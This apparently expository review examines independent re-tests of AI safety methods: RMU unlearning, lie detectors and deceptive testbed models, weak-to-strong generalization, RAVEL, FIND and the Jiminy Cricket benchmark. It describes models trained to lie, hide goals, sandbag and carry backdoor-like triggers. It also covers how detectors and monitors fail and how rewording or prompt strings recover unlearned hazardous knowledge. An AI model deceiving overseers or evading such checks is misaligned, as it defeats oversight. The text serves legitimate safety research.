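OFMU beats RMU on both measures in all six settings, but this is a first reported win and should be given less weight, as usual. The neutral comparison, between NPO and RMU, is mixed. NPO has the higher forget quality in five of the six settings, and each method has the higher utility in three. RMU has the better truth ratio, a third measure, in all six, though in one case the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Anyone who picked the measure after seeing these numbers could report a win for either method, so the measure has to be chosen before the results are known.

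RMU has clearly better forget quality than SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO, in one setting and clearly worse in another. In the other four settings, both methods score almost zero.

RMU's utility on Llama-2 falls from 0.62 to 0.02 when the share of data to forget rises from 1% to 5%, but stays near 0.59 on Llama-3.2. Since the collapse occurs on only one model, it could easily come from unsuitable settings. The task is also different, because RMU was designed to remove a whole area of knowledge, while TOFU requires removing facts about particular people and keeping very similar facts about others. These results are a reason not to assume RMU is the best choice for every kind of unlearning, but they hardly affect its ranking on hazardous knowledge.

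More recent papers do not necessarily add to the count. Yang and colleagues use WMDP as one of their three benchmarks and apply their approach to seven unlearning methods, but not to RMU. A citation search would find their paper, but the second step would exclude it. So far, one neutral comparison favours RMU over LLMU, and another has mixed results for RMU and NPO. It is too early to calculate a win rate, and it remains uncertain how RMU compares with the newest methods.

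### Has the knowledge gone?

RMU could outperform every other method and still fail to remove the knowledge. If all the methods only stop a model from expressing what it knows, the one that does this with the least damage will correctly rank first. That ranking is enough for a researcher looking for a strong baseline, but a company that wants to rely on RMU as a safeguard needs to know whether the knowledge is gone, and outperforming LLMU can't establish that.

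Li and colleagues did test this separately. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance at every layer. An automated search for prompts that would extract the knowledge also failed, though they tried it on only two questions. They cautioned that RMU changes just three layers and so may obscure the knowledge more than it removes it. They also reported that later training can restore the lost scores. They intended the method for models that a company serves from its own computers, and said it would not protect models whose weights are public.

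Doshi and Stickland conclude that both LLMU and RMU teach the model to filter out certain questions. Some of their evidence comes from the questions that the unlearned models did answer. On hazardous biology, the Zephyr model treated with LLMU got 68.9% of these right, slightly more than the original model's 66.5%, while the one treated with RMU got only 39.1% right. The models may have answered only the easier questions, but the gap suggests that LLMU mostly suppressed answers while RMU did more to disrupt the underlying knowledge.

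Their most striking result is for LLMU, where asking the questions differently raised accuracy more than tenfold. For RMU on WMDP, the highest accuracies they reached by rewording were 29.3% and 21.3% in biology and 24.1% and 16.4% in cybersecurity. Guessing would give 25%. Since they counted a failure to answer as wrong, accuracy could double just because the model started guessing. On WMDP, these tests are therefore weak evidence that RMU left the knowledge in place.

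Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that current tests can make unlearning look better or worse than it is. One problem is that a model may learn during a test what it is supposed to have forgotten. They trained a small model that predates TOFU on questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy also rose on questions about other invented authors it had never encountered. It must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written, so a similar rise in an unlearned model would not prove that old knowledge had come back.

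Prompts can add information too. Feng and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which a chosen string of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to almost 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold about 100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits. Encoding the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers.

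I doubt that the string supplied the answers, because the researchers chose it using fewer than ten questions, which could not have given away the answers to the rest. But a string can raise scores in other ways. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues chose a string using a model that had memorised the test, and that string raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. It may have conveyed some facts or just made the model better at multiple-choice questions.

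Results also depend on how answers are scored. Feng and colleagues found that one prompt-based test nearly restored the original accuracy when they scored the letter the model rated most likely, but restored little of it when they scored the text of the answer. A WMDP score near 25% means that a model no longer picks the right letter under one scoring rule, and a recovered score may mean only that it picks the right letter again.

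A better test would compare the unlearned model with one that never learned the material, using the same retraining and prompts for both. If both improved equally, the improvement would come from the retraining or prompts. Researchers can do this with little compute on TOFU, because its data describes invented authors that a model trained without it cannot know about. For WMDP, they would need a comparable model trained without the hazardous papers or anything else that covers the same facts, which takes far more compute than running RMU.

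## Testing the method on other people's data: lie detectors

Most re-tests of steering methods reused the benchmark from the original paper, so they provide little evidence of how a method performs on data its authors didn't help create. Lie detection provides better evidence because several groups have built their own datasets of lies and run older detectors on them. The results are mostly discouraging, but some of the failures may be due to problems with the datasets.

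### What a lie detector measures

Researchers usually count a language model's statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. They find out what the model believes by asking the same question without any pressure to lie and checking that it answers consistently. This separates lies from honest mistakes but doesn't account for whether the model means to deceive anyone.

Some lie detectors ask the model follow-up questions after a suspected lie and look for a pattern in its answers. Others are probes, simple classifiers that use the model's activations to tell lies from honest replies. In the third main approach, a judge reads the conversation. The judge can be another model or the same model in a new conversation, and it may also see the chain of thought, the reasoning some models write before they answer.

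Most of the scores below are either AUROC or balanced accuracy. AUROC, called AUC in the SMOTE studies, is the probability that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest reply. Chance is 0.5, and a lower AUROC means the detector tends to rank honest replies above lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector flags and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag. It depends on the threshold a score must reach for the detector to flag a reply, which researchers often set so that the detector flags 1% of ordinary answers. A detector that ranks every lie above every honest reply has an AUROC of 1, but if all its scores fall below the threshold, it flags nothing and has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

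### Early detectors and their re-tests

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues built both a collection of lies and a lie detector in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). They gathered more than 20,000 questions on topics such as general knowledge, mathematics and translation, and kept those the model under test normally answered correctly. They then got models to lie by instructing them to or by fine-tuning them on dialogues in which one speaker always lies.

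After each answer, they asked the model the same 48 yes/no questions, whatever the answer had been about. Of these, 24 were about lying, 10 were factual and 14 were ambiguous, including some that made no sense. They reset the conversation after each question so that one reply could not affect the next. A logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, then used the 48 replies to estimate the probability that the original answer was a lie.

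Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the classifier only on lies that GPT-3.5 told when instructed to. Without retraining, it also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, and on lies told to please a user or make a sale. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.76 for lies told to achieve a goal. Pacchiardi and colleagues did not tune the 48 questions they wrote, so the method had unusually little tuning for a new one. But the same team created all the new settings, and the lies in those settings may have had more in common than the team realised.

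Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, re-tested a close variant with 50 questions. It had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 on trivia questions that models answered under instructions to lie or to be honest. This supports the basic idea, but they trained a new classifier for each model, so they did not test the more surprising claim that one classifier works on other models without retraining.

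Also in 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations, using their own collection of true and false statements. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann later found problems with such classifiers. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that these classifiers can rely on negation, and can rank statements backwards when a pattern that matched the truth in training is reversed. For example, a classifier trained on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" could learn only whether the two places belong together. It would then label the true statement "Paris is not in Japan" as false.

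Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later reused Azaria and Mitchell's statements as training data. They paired the statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and trained a linear probe on the difference in activations. They reported that this probe, known as the Apollo probe, detected at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary answers.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled over all the ordinary answers, instead of from each answer's average score. With the threshold set correctly, the probe caught 73.2% of lies on the same role-playing data. The correction doesn't change how the probe ranks replies, so its AUROC stays the same. But the original threshold must have been too lenient, so the 96% came with more false alarms than the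 paper claimed.

### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench in November 2025. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The models wrote the replies themselves, in seven settings:

| Dataset | What the model lies about |
|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself, for example by claiming to be human |
| Instructed deception | Facts, because the prompt tells it to deceive |
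| Insider trading | Its conduct in an insider-trading scenario |
| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a hazardous question, when the user has a harmful purpose |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows the answer to such a question |
| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender, after training to know it and deny it |
| Soft trigger | Yes/no questions, after training to answer wrongly when a certain kind of phrase appears |

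According to Al Zami and colleagues, probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions had balanced accuracy near chance on most of the datasets. A judge did best overall but could not detect the lies in the knowledge report, because the conversation doesn't show what the model knows.

Al Zami and colleagues then examined the knowledge report for one model, Llama-3.3-70B. The benchmark's probe, which used activations from layer 20, had an AUROC of 0.12. A probe trained in the same way on layer 40 scored 0.936, so the low score partly reflected the choice of layer. But even the layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies at the standard threshold, so it would have looked useless judged by balanced accuracy alone.

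The high AUROC is also misleading. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, as are 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using the model's activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies with the exact words "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The layer-40 probe's AUROC fell to 0.779, not far above 0.733, the top of the range for random directions. The dataset can therefore make a useful probe look worthless, and it can also give a high AUROC to a method that only searches for a few words.

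Some of the answers that the labels rely on may also be wrong. The harm-pressure questions come from the WMDP benchmark. Cooney and colleagues checked WMDP using a model without safety refusals, which flagged about 30% of the questions, mostly for apparently incorrect official answers. Their manual spot checks suggested a similar error rate. In Llama's harm-pressure choice data, the checker disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

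A wrong official answer doesn't necessarily make the label wrong, because a lie depends on what the model believes. In the worst case, where every disagreement is a wrong label, a perfect detector would appear to catch 66% of lies and pass 87% of honest replies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.765. Errors on that scale would hide a lot of progress, but they could not alone lower a good detector's score to 0.5.

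Other teams now use Liars' Bench as an outside test. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests probes on four of its datasets, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on instructed deception and tests them on three other kinds of lie. The second study has data on all three for Llama, but only on the convincing game for Gemma and only on the two harm-pressure datasets for Mistral and Qwen, so the models' average scores would not all cover the same kinds of lie.

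### Anthropic's dishonest models and the MASK benchmark

In the same month, the AI company Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that lie in five settings. The researchers adapted the settings from earlier work and built most of the data themselves. They allowed no labelled examples from these settings, since a company that suspects its model of lying would not have any.

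The simplest technique, quoting a model's reply back to it and asking whether it contained anything false, had an average AUROC of 0.82. The best technique was to fine-tune the model on unrelated examples of honesty before asking, which raised the average to 0.88. Probes did worse than both. Wang and colleagues found clear progress hard to make, a more modest assessment than most researchers give of their own techniques.

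One of the five settings comes from MASK, a 2025 benchmark by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues that separates honesty from accuracy. MASK records what a model believes when nothing is at stake, then puts the model under pressure, for example by having it play a politician's campaign staffer. If the answer under pressure contradicts the belief, MASK counts the model as dishonest. The MASK paper is also a joint paper, since it introduces interventions that improve a model's score.

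A search found teams that reused MASK's questions but none that re-ran its interventions, so those results are still unconfirmed. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a method could do well on MASK and still fail elsewhere. They included MASK as an easy test for lie detectors. Their best combination of fine-tuning and prompting for improving honesty brought the honesty rate on MASK to around 80% or higher, but the average over all five settings was 65%. They made the least progress with a model trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having one. They also say that part of their training data resembled MASK, so even MASK didn't test the method on an entirely new kind of data.

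MASK may mislabel answers as lies when the model plays a role. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that a model playing a company spokesman may take on the spokesman's beliefs during the conversation. Its answer would then contradict what it said earlier without being a lie.

That study, also from Anthropic, included MASK questions among 12 settings in which open models produced their own lies. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families. They first labelled the data automatically, for instance by checking whether pressure had changed an answer, then had GPT-5 review the cases with full information. The review changed about 25% of the labels. Many of the answers first labelled as lies probably just varied from one attempt to the next.

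The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to detect whether a reply was a lie, using half the types of lie for training. On those types, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types, it was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. If they had tested only on new examples of the training types, as many papers do, they could have reported a near-perfect lie detector.

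The detector transferred best between similar settings. Training it on cases where a model denied being able to handle pictures made of text characters helped it detect cases where a model deliberately played bad chess, since both involve claiming an inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. The labels were still uncertain after the review, because GPT-5 agreed with a human on 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the type, and that check used at most about ten cases per type.

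The evidence that more varied training data helps lie detectors generalize is mixed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one type of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, while a probe trained on every type did well on all of them. The second result shows that one probe can cover many types of lie, but it doesn't show that the probe would catch a new type. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports a mean AUC of 0.721 over ten datasets for the best single probe. Picking the best probe for each dataset would raise the mean to 0.797, but researchers would have to see the test results before choosing. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a joint paper, tries variety on a larger scale, with probes and 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Most of the families are older datasets with added follow-up questions, so its probes also need testing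 on other people's data.

### Testbed models that may not be lying

A developer would most like to catch a model that has learned a secret aim in training and lies to hide it. Nobody has a confirmed collection of such models, so researchers train testbed models to lie. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may just produce the words as a reflex. It isn't lying in either case, so a lie detector that doesn't flag the statement is correct.

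Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open testbed models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. For three families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One of these three was trained to underperform, and its developers wrote that the models probably did not think of themselves as underperforming.

The underlying model can be a problem too. Many of the testbeds use Llama-3.3-70B, which sometimes reports behaviours it doesn't have. Cooney and colleagues asked it about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have, such as making up citations, and it answered that it had them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A model that reports on itself this poorly may not know about a behaviour that training did give it.

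This makes results on these models hard to interpret. A detector may fail because there was no lie to find, or succeed by picking up only traces of the training.

The UK team therefore trained 13 testbed models of its own, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. They have seven hidden behaviours between them, including inventing citations, deliberately doing badly on maths questions written in English, and acting on a secret belief about the user's gender. To make each model, Cooney and colleagues wrote instructions describing the behaviour and collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions. They then removed the instructions and trained the model on lightly edited versions of the responses. The finished model mentions the behaviour in its chain of thought but denies it in its answer.

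The researchers discarded any response whose chain of thought did not clearly show the belief. This filter alone would be weak evidence, because they had also trained the chain of thought, so they tested some of the models on tasks that rely on the belief without asking about it. For example, a model that thinks the user is a woman should use feminine endings when it translates her diary into French. The gender models acted on the trained belief in 60% of such cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. The model from Liars' Bench that should believe the user is male acted on that belief in 49%.

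Cooney and colleagues ran four detectors, including their own Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no to whether it lied in its last message. The table gives the median scores of the three detectors that do not use the chain of thought.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
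| Unrelated questions (Pacchiardi and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

This paper also introduces both a benchmark and a method, so its own detector's win is weaker evidence. On trained lies, the Did-You-Lie probe leads the Apollo probe by 0.13 in balanced accuracy, but their AUROCs are equal, so the new probe was no better at ranking lies above honest replies. Its advantage is that its threshold still worked on the testbed models, which matters in practice.

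The fourth detector, a judge that reads the chain of thought, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that it had an unfair advantage, because they had kept only lies that show up in the chain of thought. Any verified testbed will have some bias of this kind. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the testbed can include only lies that somebody has found a way to detect.

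### Aletheia's Quest

A contest in July 2026 separated the people who set the test from those who proposed the methods. Cadenza Labs, a research group, ran the contest, Aletheia's Quest, with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that gives researchers remote access to the internals of large models. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector. One track limited teams to the conversation, further questions to the suspect model, and a small judge model, while the other also let them use the suspect model's internals.

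Teams got feedback on two validation sets, Iris and Notus, but the final ranking depended on hidden data. EleutherAI, a research group that competed, reported the validation AUROCs in the table, which are averaged over three families of suspect models.

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.587 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
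| Probe trained on honest and deceptive replies | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | 0.740 | 0.523 | 0.632 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.565 |
| EleutherAI, conversation only | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, with internals | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The organisers ran the first five detectors as baselines. In its own paper, the Did-You-Lie probe had the best balanced accuracy of the detectors without a chain of thought, but here it had the lowest average of the three probes. All three were close to chance on Notus, so its lower average comes entirely from Iris. Its Iris score also varied a lot between models, from 0.338 on Gemma to 0.854 on Qwen, the family used for the UK testbeds.

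The organisers' simple judge had nearly solved Iris before the contest began, so the set was too easy to show which good judges were better, as EleutherAI complained. Scores on both sets are probably also inflated by tuning. Teams could submit a new version every 30 minutes, and EleutherAI's two researchers evaluated about 290 detector modules on their own data and the contest's. On the last day another team, SAIN, overtook them with AUROCs of about 0.95 and 0.97 in the two tracks. The hidden data was meant to correct for such tuning.

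After the contest, Al Zami and colleagues tested their own detector on the hidden datasets. The detector combines two directions, one between honest and deceptive role-play and one between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can. On Llama's five datasets in Liars' Bench, it had an average AUROC of 0.906, against 0.778 for a standard probe at the same layer. They then fixed their procedure before looking at any of the contest's test data. On the eight hidden datasets they could use, their detector scored 0.657, which would have placed 16th among 30 entries, and the standard probe scored 0.784, which would have placed fifth.

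Both comparisons used other people's data. But Al Zami and colleagues developed their detector with Liars' Bench in mind, and even borrowed the wording of one of its datasets. The contest was the first test they could not have tuned for. Different suspect models may also explain part of the reversal, just as different agent safety benchmarks can produce conflicting rankings. Still, Al Zami and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the reversal.

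A detector can score well in the contest without finding signs of lying. EleutherAI demonstrated this with 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma always answered correctly and half of which it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. That reply is a lie only if Gemma did know the answer, and nothing in the reply shows whether it did. Three judges still distinguished the lies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. The best explanation is that models tend to know the same things, so a judge that knows an answer can guess that Gemma knows it too. Such guesses would not help a judge detect a lie about the model's own aims.

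### Finding the cause of a failure

When a detector fails on new data, a few checks can show whether to blame the detector or the data.

1. Run the detector on its original data first. If the original score doesn't come back, the problem is in the code or the original claim, as with the Apollo probe's 96%.
2. Compare the AUROC with the balanced accuracy. A good AUROC with a balanced accuracy near 0.5 suggests an unsuitable threshold. Try several layers as well, if the detector is a probe.
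3. Ask someone who hasn't seen the detector's scores to check a sample of the labels. Under the definition in Liars' Bench, for instance, a reply can count as a lie even if it begins by giving the right answer and announcing that a deceptive one will follow.
4. Check that the model acts on its supposed belief in tasks where nobody asks about it.
5. Train a probe on part of the new benchmark and test it on the rest. If this fails as well, the labels may be mostly noise, or the information may not be in the activations in a form that a probe can use. If it works, check that a simple search for certain words doesn't work equally well.
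6. Where training has given the model a secret, give the same secret to an untrained copy in its instructions. If the detector fails there too, the training is not to blame.

In the knowledge report, a probe trained on Liars' Bench itself was the only detector in the benchmark that caught the lies. Its success shows that the labels are not just noise, but doesn't prove that the probe recognises lying, because the fifth check also finds the telltale wording.

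The sixth check gives clearer answers. Cooney and colleagues put the user's gender in an ordinary Qwen model's instructions and told the model to deny knowing it. The model can use that information directly in its reasoning and its answers to other questions, so there is little doubt that the denial is false and that the model has what it needs to know this. The Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, and the unrelated-questions method had 0.51. Both miss this sort of lie even when the belief is secure, so doubtful beliefs alone can't explain their failure on the trained gender models.

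The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the same prompted lies, so it can detect them, and its score dropped only when fine-tuning replaced the instructions. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning caused the drop. It may have changed the activations that the probe relies on, or it may have turned some of the denials into reflexes rather than lies. The French translations show that the model uses its belief about gender elsewhere, which is evidence against the reflex explanation, but they can't show what the model believes when it denies knowing.

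## Further safety papers with both parts, and what later tests found

Many researchers work on model steering, unlearning and lie detection, so competing methods soon follow a new one. Four other papers that introduce both a benchmark and a method cover training a model on a weaker model's answers, finding concepts inside a model, describing what part of a network does, and stopping game-playing agents from doing harm. They were chosen without regard to what later tests found.

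### Weak-to-strong generalization

People may one day have to supervise models that know more than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built a test of this problem at OpenAI in which a small model stands in for the people. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
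2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling it could reach with perfect supervision.

The measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 60%. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of zero.

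Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and OpenAI's data on which ChatGPT replies people prefer. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a much older model. On the preference data, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

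The paper's best-known method is the confidence loss, which encourages the student to trust its own answer when it disagrees with the supervisor. In its simplest form, the student trains towards a mixture of the two:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the student leans towards "no", and α is 0.5, the target is 0.35. Training therefore pushes the student towards "no", whereas ordinary training would push it towards "yes". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

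Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process. The large gain with GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to come from tuning on the test. The chart of headline results gives a more favorable picture, because it shows the best method for each kind of task, which differs each time. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that none of their methods works in every setting, and they offer them as proofs of concept.

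EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen1.5) and a student of 8 billion (Llama 3) on 25 datasets, including those from the original paper. Every model was nearly perfect on four of the datasets, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21, replicating the basic effect.

The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but EleutherAI calls the evidence weak, with one-sided p-values of 0.135 and 0.079 from two statistical tests. A sign test, which counts wins and ignores their size, would give about 0.013. The p-values differ because the margins tended to be larger on the five datasets where the confidence loss did worse.

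This re-test provides little evidence about the claim about the 80%, which depends on a huge gap between student and supervisor. EleutherAI's student has 16 times as many parameters as its supervisor, which means a 256-fold difference in training compute if compute grows with the square of the parameter count, as EleutherAI assumes. The compute used for the original models varies by a factor of about ten million. EleutherAI read the original charts as predicting little effect at its own model sizes, and warns that larger models may behave differently.

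*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) proposes a different loss, but also tries the confidence loss and finds that it "slightly enhances" the student. It gives the student's own answers a weight of only 0.2, against EleutherAI's 0.5, because those answers can destabilize training when batches are small. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the confidence loss as one of several baselines for another new method. The outside evidence so far supports a small gain when the gap between supervisor and student is modest. Testing the large gain would require a tiny supervisor and a very large student, which a group with enough compute could now do with open models.

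### RAVEL and MDAS

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, such as which part of its activations holds a particular fact. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of a thing, so that changing it leaves the other attributes the same. The test gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the feature the method identified as the continent with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". After the same swap in "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French". The score is the average of how often the targeted answer changes correctly and how often the other answers stay the same.

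The new method, MDAS, builds on distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a few directions in the activations such that swapping the values along them changes the targeted answer. MDAS adds a second training goal, which is to leave the other answers unchanged. Huang and colleagues added the same goal to an older method that selects individual neurons. The table gives scores in percent for Llama2-7B.

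| What the researchers swap | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at that position | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, with the second goal | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

MDAS trains on both of the quantities that RAVEL measures, while DAS trains on only one, so MDAS's lead over DAS is expected. MDAS can't have won by memorising the test entities or prompts, since these are new. A more informative result is that plain DAS beats the neuron method even when the neuron method trains on both quantities. This supports the paper's broader claim that models spread a concept over many neurons.

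The scores are probably a little high, because Huang and colleagues tried each method at all 32 layers and reported its best score on the test data, although they had set aside separate development data. This favours every method, so it may not have changed their ranking. The autoencoder's low score is more doubtful, since they trained the autoencoder themselves and used only one way of choosing its features, and on AxBench the choice of features made a large difference.

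Other researchers have used the benchmark more than the method. *SAEBench* (2025) uses RAVEL to score sparse autoencoders, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.717 for one of them on Gemma-2-2B. This score is not directly comparable to the 65.6% for MDAS, which was measured on a different model. SAEBench also trains a mask to choose which features to swap, whereas Huang and colleagues chose them with a simple classifier.

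The closest thing to a re-test is *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), another interpretability benchmark. DAS did best at locating concepts, and autoencoder features did no better than raw neurons. The comparison is not neutral, however, because Atticus Geiger also worked on RAVEL and DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports "substantial improvements" from entries that used non-linear methods in a later contest on the same benchmark. Learning from swaps has therefore done well on a second benchmark, but the winning method was DAS rather than MDAS, and no independent test of MDAS turned up.

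### FIND and its interpretability agent

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 2,000 small functions that imitate parts of a neural network. One returns the capital of any country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined". The method being tested can feed inputs to a function and receives the outputs, then must describe what the function does. The team wrote the functions, so it knows the correct descriptions, which researchers rarely have for a real network.

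The method introduced with the benchmark is a language-model agent that picks its own inputs, forms a hypothesis and tests it. The main baseline gets a fixed list of inputs and describes the outputs without experimenting. A third version starts from the list and then experiments. To score a description, a judge uses it to pick the matching example out of three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. These are the success rates with GPT-4:

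| Type of function | Agent alone | Fixed list | List, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to a concept, such as road transport | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Maps one fact to another, such as country to capital | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The paper's introduction claims that the agents outperform non-interactive methods. The table supports this for factual relations, but on concepts the agent alone trails the baseline by 33 points. The results section calls this gap "a small improvement" for the baseline. Even when the agent starts from the list, it only matches the baseline.

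The baseline had an advantage, though, because people had written its input lists, each with two inputs related to the function and eight unrelated ones. An agent that starts with everyday words like "apple" and "car" may never discover that a function responds to arachnids. Part of the 33-point gap therefore reflects which method started with good inputs. A fairer comparison would give both methods inputs found by an automatic search.

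Schwettmann and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Vicuna as the judge, which avoided the bias of having GPT-4 grade its own descriptions. But Vicuna also implements the functions in the table, and the judge may group words into concepts in the same unusual ways. This would affect all three versions. The paper prominently reports that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, which makes clear that the problem is not solved.

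Two searches found no outside group that had re-run the agent on FIND. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines a different kind of test, in which an agent tries to replicate an explanation that researchers have already found. An agent may pass by remembering the published analysis or relying on superficial cues, and the explanation may be subjective or incomplete. FIND largely avoids subjective or incomplete explanations because its numeric and string functions are code. An agent could still remember the functions, which have been public since 2023. A re-run with a current model would also need the fixed-list baseline run with that model, because otherwise a higher score may only mean that language models have improved.

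### Jiminy Cricket and the artificial conscience

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) turned 25 text adventure games from the 1980s into a test of moral behaviour. Over six months, a group of students read more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code, marked every morally significant action a player could take, and rated its severity from 1 to 3. Murder counts as 3 and theft as 2. An agent's immorality score is the total severity of the harm it does to others in one run of a game.

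Their method, CMPS, adds a classifier to an existing game-playing agent called CALM. The agent gives each action a value, Q, based on the points it expects to win. CMPS subtracts 10 from this value if the classifier's immorality score for the action exceeds a threshold. For example, an attack valued at 3 would drop to −7, and the agent would almost certainly choose something else. The classifier learned from ETHICS, an earlier collection of moral judgements that some of the same researchers compiled, and did not train on the labels in the games.

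| Player | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM with CMPS | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM with the games' own moral labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Hendrycks and colleagues write that CMPS reduces immorality by 64%, with reductions in 23 of the 25 games. In their table, the immorality score falls by 1.23 from 3.13, or 39%, with reductions in 22 games. The 64% may come from dividing the fall by the new score instead of the old one, which gives 65%. Elsewhere, they report a 39% reduction in immorality per point of progress.

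More than half of the total fall comes from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. In the other 23, the average drops from 2.53 to 1.88, or about a quarter, which is still worthwhile. The claim that the method doesn't reduce performance is weaker, because no agent averaged even 4% completion. Banning immoral actions might greatly reduce the performance of an agent that could finish the games, because 17.2% of the rewarded actions in the expert walkthroughs are immoral and such an agent would sometimes need to take them to progress.

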